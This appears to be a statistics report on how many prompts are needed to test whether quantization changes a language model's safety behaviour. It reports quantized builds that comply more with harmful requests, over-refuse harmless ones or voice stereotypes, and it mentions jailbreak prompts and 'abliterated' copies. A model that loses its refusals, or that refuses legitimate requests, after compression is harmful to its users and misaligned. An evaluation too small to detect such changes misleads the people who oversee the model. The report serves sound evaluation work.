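# Sample sizes for safety evaluations of quantized language models: detecting a small change and establishing that there is none

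## Why finding no significant difference does not show that safety is unchanged

Quantization makes a language model smaller by storing its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, in fewer bits. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per weight, and quantizing it to run on cheaper hardware means rounding those weights to the much smaller set of values that 8 or 4 bits can represent. The rounding changes the whole model slightly, so it could also affect whatever makes the model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a scam. Researchers check by sending the same harmful requests to the original and the quantized copy and comparing how often each complies. They often find no statistically significant difference. An evaluation will usually give this result if safety is unchanged, but a small enough evaluation will usually give it even if quantization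 has made the model less safe.

### Quantization and the copy that people run

Quantization greatly reduces the memory a model needs. Mistral, a French developer, estimates that its 7.3-billion-weight model Mistral 7B takes 14.6 GB at 16 bits per weight, 7.3 GB at 8 bits and 3.65 GB at 4 bits. Some methods go as low as 1 or 2 bits. Arithmetic on whole numbers can also run faster, according to *Quantization concepts*, a guide from Hugging Face, the main public host of openly released models.

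Quantization reduces numerical precision, since eight bits can represent only 256 distinct values and four bits only 16. Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Quantization* gives the example of two numbers, 3.08 and 3.02, that both become the integer 36 on an 8-bit scale. Converting 36 back into a decimal gives the same number for both, so the difference between them is lost. A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. If a refusal and a compliant opening were almost equally likely, errors of this kind can change which one the model produces, in either direction.

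"The 4-bit version" of a model is usually ambiguous. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that two copies with the same nominal bit width can differ in the rounding method, the sample of text used to guide the rounding, the layers left at higher precision and the software that runs the result. This report therefore uses "build" to mean one specific version of a model's weights, such as the 16-bit original or a 4-bit copy made by a particular method. A safety result for one 4-bit build does not automatically apply to another.

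The people who quantize a model are often not the people who trained it. LM Studio's *Qwen3 4B GGUF* page, for example, offers a copy for personal computers that the Qwen team trained and a third party called bartowski quantized. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, notes that re-uploads for local use are especially common for small, popular models.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that developers evaluate at full precision, that the compressed build inherits the evaluation, and that hardly anyone rechecks. He also claims that almost every language model with a broad audience is quantized. This is harder to verify because his article gives no count, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 4% of downloads on Hugging Face to quantized derivatives. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because a company can download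 a model once and serve it to many people. The number of conversations that run on quantized builds is unknown, but Ferrara's point about inherited evaluations doesn't depend on it.

Checking that a quantized model still writes well is no substitute for testing its safety. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found quantized models whose text quality held steady while their refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Drops at the upper end of that range would show up in almost any direct safety evaluation, but changes of a few points are harder to detect.

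### How a refusal evaluation yields a rate

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a typical set-up in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They sent all 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, to eight small models, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each model replied with up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. A judge then labelled each reply. A judge can be a classifier, a second language model or something cruder. The baseline judge in this study was a list of 30 phrases typical of refusals, and a reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of them near its beginning.

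The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Both are calculated by counting the judge's labels, so they depend on the judge's rule as well as on the model. In *PowerBench* (2026), the judge counts a reply as a refusal unless it gives significant help toward the goal of the request, so a reply that first declines and then helps counts as help. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, does not count replies labeled "unclear" as refusals.

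Both builds receive the same prompts, so an analyst can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that on 500 harmful prompts, the quantized build complies with 30 that the original refused and refuses 20 that the original complied with. These 50 prompts are discordant pairs, and their share of all prompts, here 10%, is the churn. The shift is the quantized build's compliance rate minus the original's, here (30 − 20)/500, or +2 percentage points. On harmful prompts, a positive shift is worse because it means more compliance.

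### Two evaluations with the same non-significant result

Any set of prompts is a sample of the requests that people might send. Another 500 prompts would give a somewhat different shift, even for the same two builds. The analyst wants to know about the true shift, meaning the shift across an unlimited supply of such prompts. The usual test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that stands unless there is strong evidence against it. For a difference test, the null hypothesis is that the true shift is zero. The analyst calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a shift at least as large as the observed one if the true shift were zero. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant if the p-value is below 5%.

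A difference test can raise a false alarm when the true shift is zero, or it can miss a real shift. The 5% threshold caps the rate of false alarms but does not cap the rate of misses, which depends on the test's power. Power is the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it is designed to reach when that conclusion is true. For a difference test, this is the probability of detecting a real shift of a given size. Using more prompts increases power, and the conventional minimum is 80%.

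A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of true shifts compatible with the data, rather than one number about one hypothesis. If researchers repeated an evaluation many times with fresh prompts and calculated a 90% interval each time, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true shift. The analyst can compare the interval with a margin, which is the largest shift that the evaluators decided was too small to matter before they saw the data. The text below uses a margin of 5 points only as an illustration; choosing a margin requires a judgement about harm.

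Now take two evaluations of quantized builds, both with 10% churn and both with an observed shift of +2 points.

| | Evaluation with 200 prompts | Evaluation with 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal became compliance | 12 prompts | 30 prompts |
| Compliance became refusal | 8 prompts | 20 prompts |
| Observed shift | +2 points | +2 points |
| p-value of the difference test | about 0.50 | about 0.20 |
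| 90% confidence interval | −1.7 to +5.7 points | −0.3 to +4.3 points |

Neither result is significant, and a paper could report both in the same words, but they support different conclusions. The data from 200 prompts are compatible with a build that is slightly safer than the original and with one that complies with 57 more harmful requests per thousand. The data from 500 prompts are evidence against a shift of 5 points or more. They don't show that nothing changed (the best single estimate is still a rise of 2 points), and if the evaluators had set their margin at 3 points, this evaluation would have failed to meet it too.

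Small evaluations can miss a much larger change than this. With 50 prompts and 10% churn, there are five discordant pairs. Suppose all five went from refusal to compliance, so that the observed compliance rate rose by 10 percentage points. The exact p-value is 0.0625, the probability that five fair coin tosses all land the same way, so the rise is not significant at the 0.05 level.

A sizeable measured change can fail to reach statistical significance. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B refused 26.0% of a set of safe requests, and its 4-bit build refused 6.4 percentage points fewer, a drop of about a quarter. The p-value was 0.083 after correction for multiple tests, so the difference was not statistically significant, but it would be misleading to describe the model's behaviour as unchanged.

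### The two errors trade places

The trouble with reading a difference test as reassurance is that the reassuring verdict is the default. The evaluators get it by failing to find something, and a feeble search fails more often than a thorough one. An equivalence test reverses the default. Its null hypothesis is that the shift is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other, and the evaluators must collect enough evidence to reject that. In practice they can declare equivalence at the 5% level when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. (Evaluators who worry only about the build being worse can use the one-sided version, a non-inferiority test.)

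The 5% level limits a different error in each test. In the difference test, it caps the chance of raising an alarm about a build that hasn't changed, so evaluators depend on power alone to avoid missing a harm. In the equivalence test, it caps the chance of declaring a build safe when its rate has shifted by the margin or more. Low power in the equivalence test makes evaluators more likely to fail to clear a build whose rate has shifted by less than the margin.

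The effect of sample size turns around as well. These figures assume churn of 10% and a margin of 5 points:

| Prompts | Chance that a difference test misses a true rise of 5 points | Reach of the 90% interval either side of the observed shift | Largest observed shift that still allows "within 5 points" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 7.4 points | none |
| 100 | 65% | 5.2 points | none |
| 200 | 39% | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
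| 500 | 6% | 2.3 points | 2.7 points |

The chances of a miss come from the normal approximation. An exact test misses more often still, above all with few prompts.

An evaluator who wants a difference test to find no significant difference does best with only 50 prompts, since even a build that has become 5 points worse will pass four times out of five. An equivalence test removes this advantage. With 50 prompts, the confidence interval is wider than the equivalence margin, so even an observed shift of exactly zero can't establish equivalence, and the evaluator has to use more prompts to get a favorable result.

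At 200 prompts, a build with a true shift of zero has only about a 45% chance of passing the equivalence test. Failing to establish equivalence therefore does not show harm, just as finding no significant difference does not show that safety is unchanged. The two tests have different null hypotheses, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that the same data may lead to rejecting both, one or neither.

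### How medicine came to test for equivalence

Altman and Bland (1995) described the same problem in clinical research. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, they objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had found no significant difference between treatments. One of their examples compared a drug, octreotide, with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding veins. The investigators reported that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

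This kind of mistake can delay a useful treatment for years. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, only five of which had statistically significant results. When the trials were pooled, they showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

An obvious fix is to accept a non-significant result as long as the test had decent power. Drug researchers did this when they compared two formulations of one drug. Whether such formulations were equivalent had become a pressing question in the early 1970s, when reports of poisoning with the heart drug digoxin made it clear that tablets with the same dose could deliver different amounts of the drug to the body (Schall and Endrenyi, 2010, in *Bioequivalence*). Researchers customarily declared two formulations equivalent if the difference test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80%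 to detect a difference that would matter.

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this rule can fail to declare equivalence merely because a study is more precise. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. A study with a standard error of 6 units (the typical size of the chance error in its estimate) leads to a declaration of equivalence. A study three times as precise does not, because the same difference is now statistically significant, even though it is within the margin. The rule also fails to control the rate of wrong declarations of equivalence, the error that matters most. Users believed that it limited this rate to 5%, but the maximum rate climbs toward 20% in larger studies.

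Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommended two one-sided tests instead, one to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at or below the lower limit and one to reject the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper limit. This is the equivalence test described above (TOST), and it leads to the same conclusion as checking whether the 90% interval fits between the limits. He also criticised a rival procedure that could lead to a finding of equivalence however imprecise the data were. He wrote that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that such a study should have no chance of showing that two drugs are equivalent.

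The FDA's 1992 guidance adopted the interval rule, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio of average absorption, test product over reference, to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The rule applies to generic drugs and also to many original ones because, as Schall and Endrenyi point out, companies often sell a different formulation from the one in their clinical trials and then have to show that the two are equivalent. A developer who evaluates a 16-bit model and ships a 4-bit build is in much the same position, but is not required to show equivalence.

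In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined language-model papers that claimed improvements over earlier systems. For each test set they estimated the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a significance test on that many items would detect 80% of the time. On WNLI, a reading task with 147 test items, it was about 5.3 points, while the improvements that papers claimed averaged 1.7. Low power works against researchers who hope to find an improvement, and it makes the differences that do reach significance likely to be exaggerated. But it helps someone who hopes to show that quantization did no damage, because the test is more likely to miss any damage that occurred.

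People who make claims about compressed models still rarely use equivalence testing. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs like its original, drawn from method papers, model cards and vendor documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance. The claims concern accuracy on capability benchmarks, not safety. Singh doesn't call any of them false, but objects that readers have no declared standard to check them against.

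Other work on language models does fix a margin first. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to test whether eight models were equivalent, and repeated the analysis at 3 and 7 points to check how much the conclusion depended on that choice. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* describes three comparisons of measurement conditions on a 198-question benchmark, each with a margin registered in advance. All three were inconclusive. In two of them the interval included zero, so a difference test would have found no significant difference.

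## Choosing the safety outcome and the margin

An evaluator has to choose a safety outcome before setting a margin for it. A quantized model might comply with more harmful requests, refuse more harmless ones, or produce more stereotypes, and a change in one of these rates does not imply a change in the others. For each outcome, the evaluator also has to decide whether an improvement would matter.

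### Equivalence or non-inferiority

On harmful prompts, an equivalence test checks that compliance has not shifted by more than the margin in either direction, whereas a non-inferiority test checks only that it has not risen by more than the margin. Suppose that compliance falls by 4 points in an evaluation with 500 prompts and 10% churn, which gives a 90% interval from −6.3 to −1.7 points. With a margin of 5 points, the build passes the non-inferiority test because the upper end is below +5, but it fails the equivalence test because the lower end is below −5.

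The choice of test depends on how the evaluator will use the result. A company deciding whether to ship a 4-bit build mostly wants to rule out a rise in harmful compliance, so non-inferiority is enough. Someone who wants to reuse the original's published safety results for the quantized build needs equivalence, because a large fall in compliance would also make those results inaccurate for the build. The two limits can differ, for example a rise of 2 points and a fall of 5. Both procedures use the same test for the upper limit, so an evaluator who plans for equivalence and fails only at the lower limit can still claim non-inferiority at the margin set in advance.

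A build that refuses everything would pass a non-inferiority test on harmful prompts. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* contains a milder case. On 400 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get around a refusal), the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. But on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. This second comparison was exploratory, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, the build has also become more cautious with legitimate users, which a test on harmful prompts can't detect.

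Over-refusal therefore needs its own outcome and margin, and the harmless prompts used to measure it need to be chosen carefully. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* also used the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound alarming. The same 4-bit Llama refused these prompts 0.4 points less often than the original did, so an evaluator who had used only XSTest would have seen no sign of a problem. It is safer to pair each kind of harmful prompt with harmless prompts in the same style.

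Combining the two outcomes into one score doesn't solve the problem. One test set in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) mixes 375 harmless prompts, which the model should answer, with 125 harmful ones, which it should refuse. If a build complied with 15 more of the harmful prompts and refused 15 fewer of the harmless ones, its overall score would stay the same, but its harmful compliance rate would rise by 12 percentage points.

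Pooling several test sets can hide shifts in the same way. Gringras found that the critic lowered the safety score by 0.8 points when pooled across his four test sets, which was within his margin of 2 points. But it lowered the score by about 7.5 points on the social-bias set and raised it by 4.1 points on the truthfulness set.

### Bias in open-ended answers

Even separate tests of refusal and over-refusal miss harms that appear in ordinary answers. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B at several levels of compression. He measured refusal, over-refusal and performance on BBQ, a multiple-choice test whose ambiguous questions have "can't be determined" as the unbiased answer. He then gave the quantized versions 320 open-ended prompts in eight languages and had judge models label whether each answer endorsed a stereotype. One prompt, which Ferrara quotes in his article on inherited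 evaluations, comes from a landlord whose late-paying tenants include both college students and middle-aged people.

| Outcome | 16-bit original | 4-bit build | 2-bit build | 1-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Unbiased answer on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
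| Stereotype in open-ended answer, independent judge | not measured | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotype in open-ended answer, judge from the Qwen family | not measured | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

The first three rows barely change, even at one bit. In the fourth, a build that passes all three checks still endorses a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. Passing the short checks therefore does not rule out bias in open-ended answers.

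Ferrara's results are not enough to show that quantization caused the bias. His abstract calls increased bias the principal side effect of quantization, but he did not run the open-ended prompts on the 16-bit original, which may endorse stereotypes just as often. Whether the rate of endorsement rises with further compression also depends on the judge. It rises according to the Qwen judge, but in a smaller check that judge's labels were uncorrelated with those of two independent judges. Ferrara treats the rise as provisional.

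A second set of open-ended prompts in the same paper gives better evidence that biased text can become more common while refusal barely changes. On about 960 prompts per build, the independent judge found biased text in 13.5% of answers from the 4-bit build and 23.0% from the 2-bit build. The rate also rose under the Qwen judge. Refusal rates for the two builds differed by less than one percentage point. Ferrara suggests that refusal is robust to rounding errors because training reinforces it directly, while no stage of training directly teaches a model not to volunteer a stereotype. He presents this explanation as consistent with his data, not as proven.

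Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized builds of ten models with their originals on 13 bias test sets. Overall bias scores changed in both directions, with the widest spread on the open-ended sets. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, so an overall score could stay flat while particular groups fared worse. Quantization can also affect different kinds of bias differently. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, report that it can reduce toxicity but has no significant effect on sentiment.

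To claim that a build is no more biased than the original, an evaluator therefore needs open-ended prompts, the original's answers to them and a margin for bias. A claim about particular groups needs a separate comparison for each group. Refusal tests alone can support only a claim about refusal.

### Ways to justify a margin

The most direct way to justify a margin is by its consequences. If a build receives a million harmful requests, a rise of one percentage point in its compliance rate means that it complies with 10,000 more of them. If at most 1,000 more were acceptable, the margin would be 0.1 points, and testing it would take far more prompts than safety test sets contain.

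This approach needs numbers that evaluators rarely have. People run openly released builds on their own machines, so nobody knows how many harmful requests these builds receive. The test prompts may also be easier or harder to refuse than real requests. Compliances also vary widely in severity. A request for fake restaurant reviews and a request for help with a weapon each count as one prompt, although an evaluator might accept a 2-point rise in compliance for the first kind and no measurable rise for the second. Setting a separate margin for each category helps. But where a single reply could do catastrophic harm, no margin may be both acceptable and wide enough to test, and the evaluator then needs another kind of evidence.

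If 99 million harmless requests arrive along with the million harmful ones, a one-point rise in over-refusal would mean 990,000 more refusals of legitimate requests. Each does much less damage than a harmful compliance, but a one-point rise in each rate would add 99 times as many refusals as harmful compliances, so there is no reason to expect the two outcomes to have the same margin.

A rate per request can also understate what a persistent user will obtain. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

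1 − (1 − p)^k

A user who makes 50 attempts has a 39.5% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate per attempt is 1%, and a 63.6% chance if it is 2%. A one-point rise per attempt therefore becomes a 24-point rise per user. To keep the rise per user below 10 points from a starting rate of 1% per attempt, an evaluator would need a margin of about 0.36 points per attempt. The effect is large only at low rates, because at 40% or 42% per attempt almost everyone succeeds within 50 attempts.

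Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Suppose a model never complies with half of all requests and complies with each of the others 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 50 repetitions of a randomly chosen request succeed at least once with probability 31.8%, not 39.5%. If a model always picks the most likely token, it gives the same reply every time, so repeating the prompt gains nothing. People who learn from each refusal and reword the request can do better than the formula predicts. The 50-attempt figures are therefore better treated as a reason to be stricter at low base rates than as a forecast.

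Drug trials offer a third method. When researchers test a new drug against an established one, they often cannot ethically give anyone a placebo, so they need a margin that keeps a useless drug from passing. The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials sets this margin in two steps. Researchers first use past trials to make a cautious estimate of how much better the established drug is than a placebo, such as the lower end of the confidence interval. They then decide what fraction of that effect the new drug must preserve, and the margin is the part it may lose. In trials of heart drugs, the required fraction is often half.

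For a quantized model, safety training can be treated like the established drug. Suppose a model complies with 60% of harmful requests before safety training and 5% afterwards, an effect of 55 points. If the quantized build must preserve 95% of this effect, the margin is 5% of 55 points, or 2.75 points, and the build may comply with at most 7.75% of harmful requests. Preserving only half of the effect, as for heart drugs, would allow a rise of 27.5 points, and few people would say the resulting model had kept its safety training. The fraction has to be much stricter here, but choosing 95% rather than 90% (a margin of 5.5 points) is still a judgement.

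This method gives the widest margin to the model that was most dangerous before safety training. If the untrained model had complied with 95% of requests, the same rule would give a margin of 4.5 points, and if it had complied with 25%, only 1 point. Yet the trained model complies with 5% in every case, and an extra point of compliance does the same harm. The preserved fraction is therefore a good basis for a claim about how much of the safety training survived, but a poor one for a claim about harm.

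It also requires the compliance rate of a version without safety training, measured on the same prompts by the same judge. Developers do not always release such a version. One substitute is an "abliterated" copy, with the internal direction that drives refusal removed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* used abliterated copies for a different purpose, to write the compliant openings that it forced on the models. Evaluators should compare every quantized build with the 16-bit original. If they compare an 8-bit build with the original, a 4-bit build with the 8-bit one and a 2-bit build with the 4-bit one, each can be just within 2.75 points of the previous one while the final build is more than 8 points worse than the original.

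The last method, and probably the most common, is precedent. Recent papers on language models have used margins of 2, 3 and 5 points:

- Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that he thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision. He adds that the models he tested differ by more than this on every test set. That is a useful check, because with a margin wider than the gap between competing models, a build could fall from the best score to the worst and still count as unchanged.
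- Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, used 3 points. They studied models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and asked what happens to refusal when a server runs fewer of them to save time. Reruns of the unmodified models changed the compliance rate by up to 2.75 points, so a much narrower margin would have been within the noise of their own set-up.
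- *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* used 5 points and gives no reason.

Of these, only Gringras's choice is based on a stated view about decisions, and he doesn't derive the number from an estimate of harm. Rerun noise limits how narrow a margin a study can test, but it doesn't affect how large a shift is acceptable. Following precedent makes results easier to compare across papers, but a 5-point margin copied from a paper that gives no reason for it is still unjustified.

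### Absolute and relative margins

All of these margins are absolute, meaning they allow a change of a fixed number of percentage points whatever the original model's rate (the base rate). A relative margin allows a change of a fixed proportion of the base rate. The FDA's limits of 80% and 125% for generic drugs are relative, since they apply to a ratio. The choice makes a large difference when the base rate is very low or very high.

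| Original's compliance rate | Rate after a rise of 2 points | Relative increase | Highest rate under a relative margin of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 200% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 42% | 5% | 50% |

A rise of 2 percentage points triples the number of harmful replies if the original model's rate was 1%, but increases it by only 5% if the rate was 40%. Both rises add 20,000 harmful replies per million requests, so an evaluator who cares only about the total should treat them alike. But people may rely on a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, and for them a threefold rise in failures matters more than the total suggests. The rise also matters more at the 1% base rate when users can repeat a request, because, if attempts are independent, it adds more to their chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

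The base rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 0.4% of plain harmful requests, and the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts. A 5-point margin would allow the first rate to reach 5.4%, more than 13 times the original, and the second to reach 50.0%, an increase of one ninth. Gringras notes that his 2-point margin likewise means something different at a baseline of 98% than at 70%, so he also reports the equivalence tests separately for each test set.

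Relative margins have their own problems. At a base rate of 40%, a margin of 25% would accept a rise of 10 points, or 100,000 more harmful replies per million requests. The result also depends on which event the evaluator counts. If compliance rises from 1% to 3%, that is a 200% increase in compliance but only a 2% decrease in refusal, so a relative margin of 5% on the refusal rate would accept it. When compliance is rare, the base rate is also uncertain. Five compliances in 500 prompts give an observed rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%, and a margin set at a quarter of the observed rate would be just as uncertain.

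A reasonable compromise is to fix both an absolute and a relative limit in advance and apply the stricter one. If the limits are 2 percentage points and 25%, the relative limit applies when the original model's compliance rate is below 8%, and the absolute limit applies above that. At very low rates, the relative limit requires a great many prompts. An evaluator who can't run that many should say so rather than switch to an absolute margin that a build could meet simply because compliance is rare.

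### The objection that every margin is arbitrary

None of these methods produces a margin that everyone has to accept. A 2-point margin separates a build that is 1.9 points worse from one that is 2.1 points worse, although the two are about equally safe. An evaluator who wants a build to pass can usually find a reasonable argument for a wider margin. A critic might conclude that equivalence testing only disguises an arbitrary choice, and that reporting whether the difference was significant would be more honest.

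But a difference test also involves a tolerance, and the number of prompts sets it. With 10% churn, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 percentage points for 200 prompts and about 4 for 500. Anyone who treats a non-significant result as reassurance is in effect accepting shifts smaller than that, without stating or defending the choice.

Some margins are clearly worse than others, even though there is no sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones. If the base rate of harmful compliance is 5%, a margin of 20 points is plainly too wide, since it would let the rate reach 25%, five times the original. The choice between 1 point and 3 is debatable, and stating the margin lets people debate it.

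Declaring a margin in advance does not show that it is a good one. A developer who stands to gain from releasing a build has an interest in a generous margin, and declaring it early only prevents the developer from widening it after seeing the result. It also helps to repeat the analysis at other margins, as Gringras planned to do at 1, 3 and 5 points, and to publish the confidence interval. A reader who thinks 5 points is far too lenient for, say, a model that teenagers use can then check the result against a stricter limit.

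## Calculating the number of prompts for each question

Once the evaluators have chosen a margin, the number of prompts they need depends on which conclusion they want to reach and how often the two builds disagree. If the builds disagree on 10% of prompts, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 310 prompts, establishing equivalence within 5 points takes about 340, and ruling out a rise of 5 points takes about 250. All three numbers come from the same table of paired labels.

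### The paired table and the variance of the shift

Take the earlier evaluation with 500 harmful prompts, in which 30 prompts moved from refusal to compliance and 20 moved the other way. Suppose that the original complied with 60 of the 500. The full table is then:

| | Quantized build complies | Quantized build refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 40 | 20 |
| Original refuses | 30 | 410 |

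Each prompt gets a score of +1 if only the quantized build complied, −1 if only the original complied, and 0 if both received the same label. The average of the 500 scores is the observed shift of +2 points. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to test whether a compressed model has lost accuracy.

The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1, so the average square is simply the share of discordant prompts, which is the churn. If d is the true shift (the subscript in p_d only stands for "discordant"), then

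variance of one score = p_d − d²

standard error of the shift over n prompts = √((p_d − d²)/n)

In the example, the standard error is √((0.10 − 0.0004)/500), or 1.41 points. Omitting the squared shift changes this by less than 0.01 points, so the planning formulas below omit it. They use proportions for shifts and margins, so 5 points is entered as 0.05.

The 450 prompts on which the builds agree affect the standard error only by counting toward n. If both builds had complied with 240 of them and refused 210, the original's compliance rate would have been 52% instead of 12%, but the standard error would have been the same. So the difficulty of the prompts doesn't directly determine how many an evaluator needs. In Singh's example from capability benchmarks, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA are harder than the general-knowledge questions in MMLU (median accuracy 37% against 49%),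 but typical churn under compression is 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU. An evaluation on MMLU therefore needs almost three times as many questions.

The base rate limits how high churn can be. Exactly one of the two builds complies on each discordant prompt, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their compliance rates. If each build complies with 2% of a set of plain harmful requests, at most 4% of the prompts can be discordant. Compliance is often much more common on jailbreak prompts, so churn can be much higher on them.

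An analyst who treats the paired replies as two separate samples would replace p_d with 2p(1 − p), where p is the compliance rate. This is the churn to expect if the two builds' labels were independent. Quantized builds usually agree with their originals far more often than independence would imply. With a rate of 50% and churn of 10%, a case Kübler and colleagues work through for accuracy, the unpaired variance and the resulting number of prompts are both five times too large.

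### The exact McNemar test

The standard difference test for paired labels is McNemar's test, published in 1947, which uses only the discordant prompts. If the true shift is zero, a discordant prompt is equally likely to have moved in either direction. For the example, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.20, the probability that 50 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20.

Many programs use an approximation instead. They calculate (30 − 20)²/(30 + 20) = 2 and look this number up in a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value of 0.16. The exact test is safer when there are few discordant prompts, but it is more conservative, so it has less power. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated evaluations with 500 items and chose the true differences so that the usual planning formula gave 80% power. The median power was 79% for the approximate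 test and 76% for the exact test. Raising power from 76% to 80% takes about 10% more prompts.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided exact test, which counts only splits in the direction of degradation. It would halve the p-value in the example to 0.10. The test is reasonable for someone who only wants to detect whether a build has become worse, provided they choose the direction before seeing the data.

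### How the two one-sided tests work

An equivalence test on the same data, with a margin of 5 points, has two parts. The first tests the hypothesis that the true shift is +5 points or more. The observed shift of +2 is 3 points below that limit, or 2.13 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.017. The second tests the hypothesis that the true shift is −5 points or less. The observed shift is 7 points above that limit, or almost 5 standard errors, which gives a p-value far below 0.001. Both p-values are under 5%, so the evaluators can declare equivalence. They report the larger one, 0.017, as the p-value for the whole test.

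These tests have to use the standard error (or a more elaborate exact method). The fair-coin calculation is valid only if the discordant prompts split evenly, and they don't when the true shift is 5 points.

Each one-sided test rejects its hypothesis when the observed shift is more than 1.645 standard errors inside the limit. In symbols, the two conditions are

observed shift + 1.645 × standard error < m

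observed shift − 1.645 × standard error > −m

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so comparing the interval with the margin always gives the same result.

Running two tests at 5% each keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5%. The true shift can't be above +5 and below −5 at once, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true, and a wrong declaration of equivalence requires rejecting that one. Drug trials are often stricter. *Tutorial in Biostatistics* (Julious, 2004) gives the convention for equivalence trials as 2.5% for each test, which corresponds to a 95% interval. *Practical guide to sample size calculations* (Flight and Julious, 2016) adds that comparisons of drug formulations (the FDA rule described earlier) are an exception and use 5%. This report uses 5%, and the stricter convention would raise the equivalence numbers below by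 about 23%.

### Three formulas for 80% power

The observed shift differs from the true one by chance, and for samples of this size the distribution of that error is approximately normal. The number of prompts needed depends on how many standard errors must fit into the shift, for detecting a change, or into the margin, for establishing that there is none.

For a difference test at the two-sided 5% level, the observed shift has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. It does so 80% of the time if the true shift lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The true shift must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. Writing the standard error as √(p_d/n) and solving for n gives

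prompts to detect a shift d = 7.85 × p_d/d²

A non-inferiority test succeeds when the observed shift is at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the true shift is zero, the observed shift stays below +0.84 standard errors 80% of the time, so the margin must be 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors:

prompts for non-inferiority within m = 6.18 × p_d/m²

For equivalence, the observed shift can miss on either side. To keep the total chance of failure at 20%, the evaluators can allow only 10% above and 10% below, and cutting off 10% of a normal curve takes 1.28 standard errors instead of 0.84. The margin must then be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors:

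prompts for equivalence within m = 8.56 × p_d/m²

With 10% churn the formulas give these numbers:

| Shift or margin | Detect a shift of this size | Equivalence, true shift zero | Non-inferiority, true shift zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 8,560 | 6,180 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,140 | 1,550 |
| 3 points | 870 | 950 | 690 |
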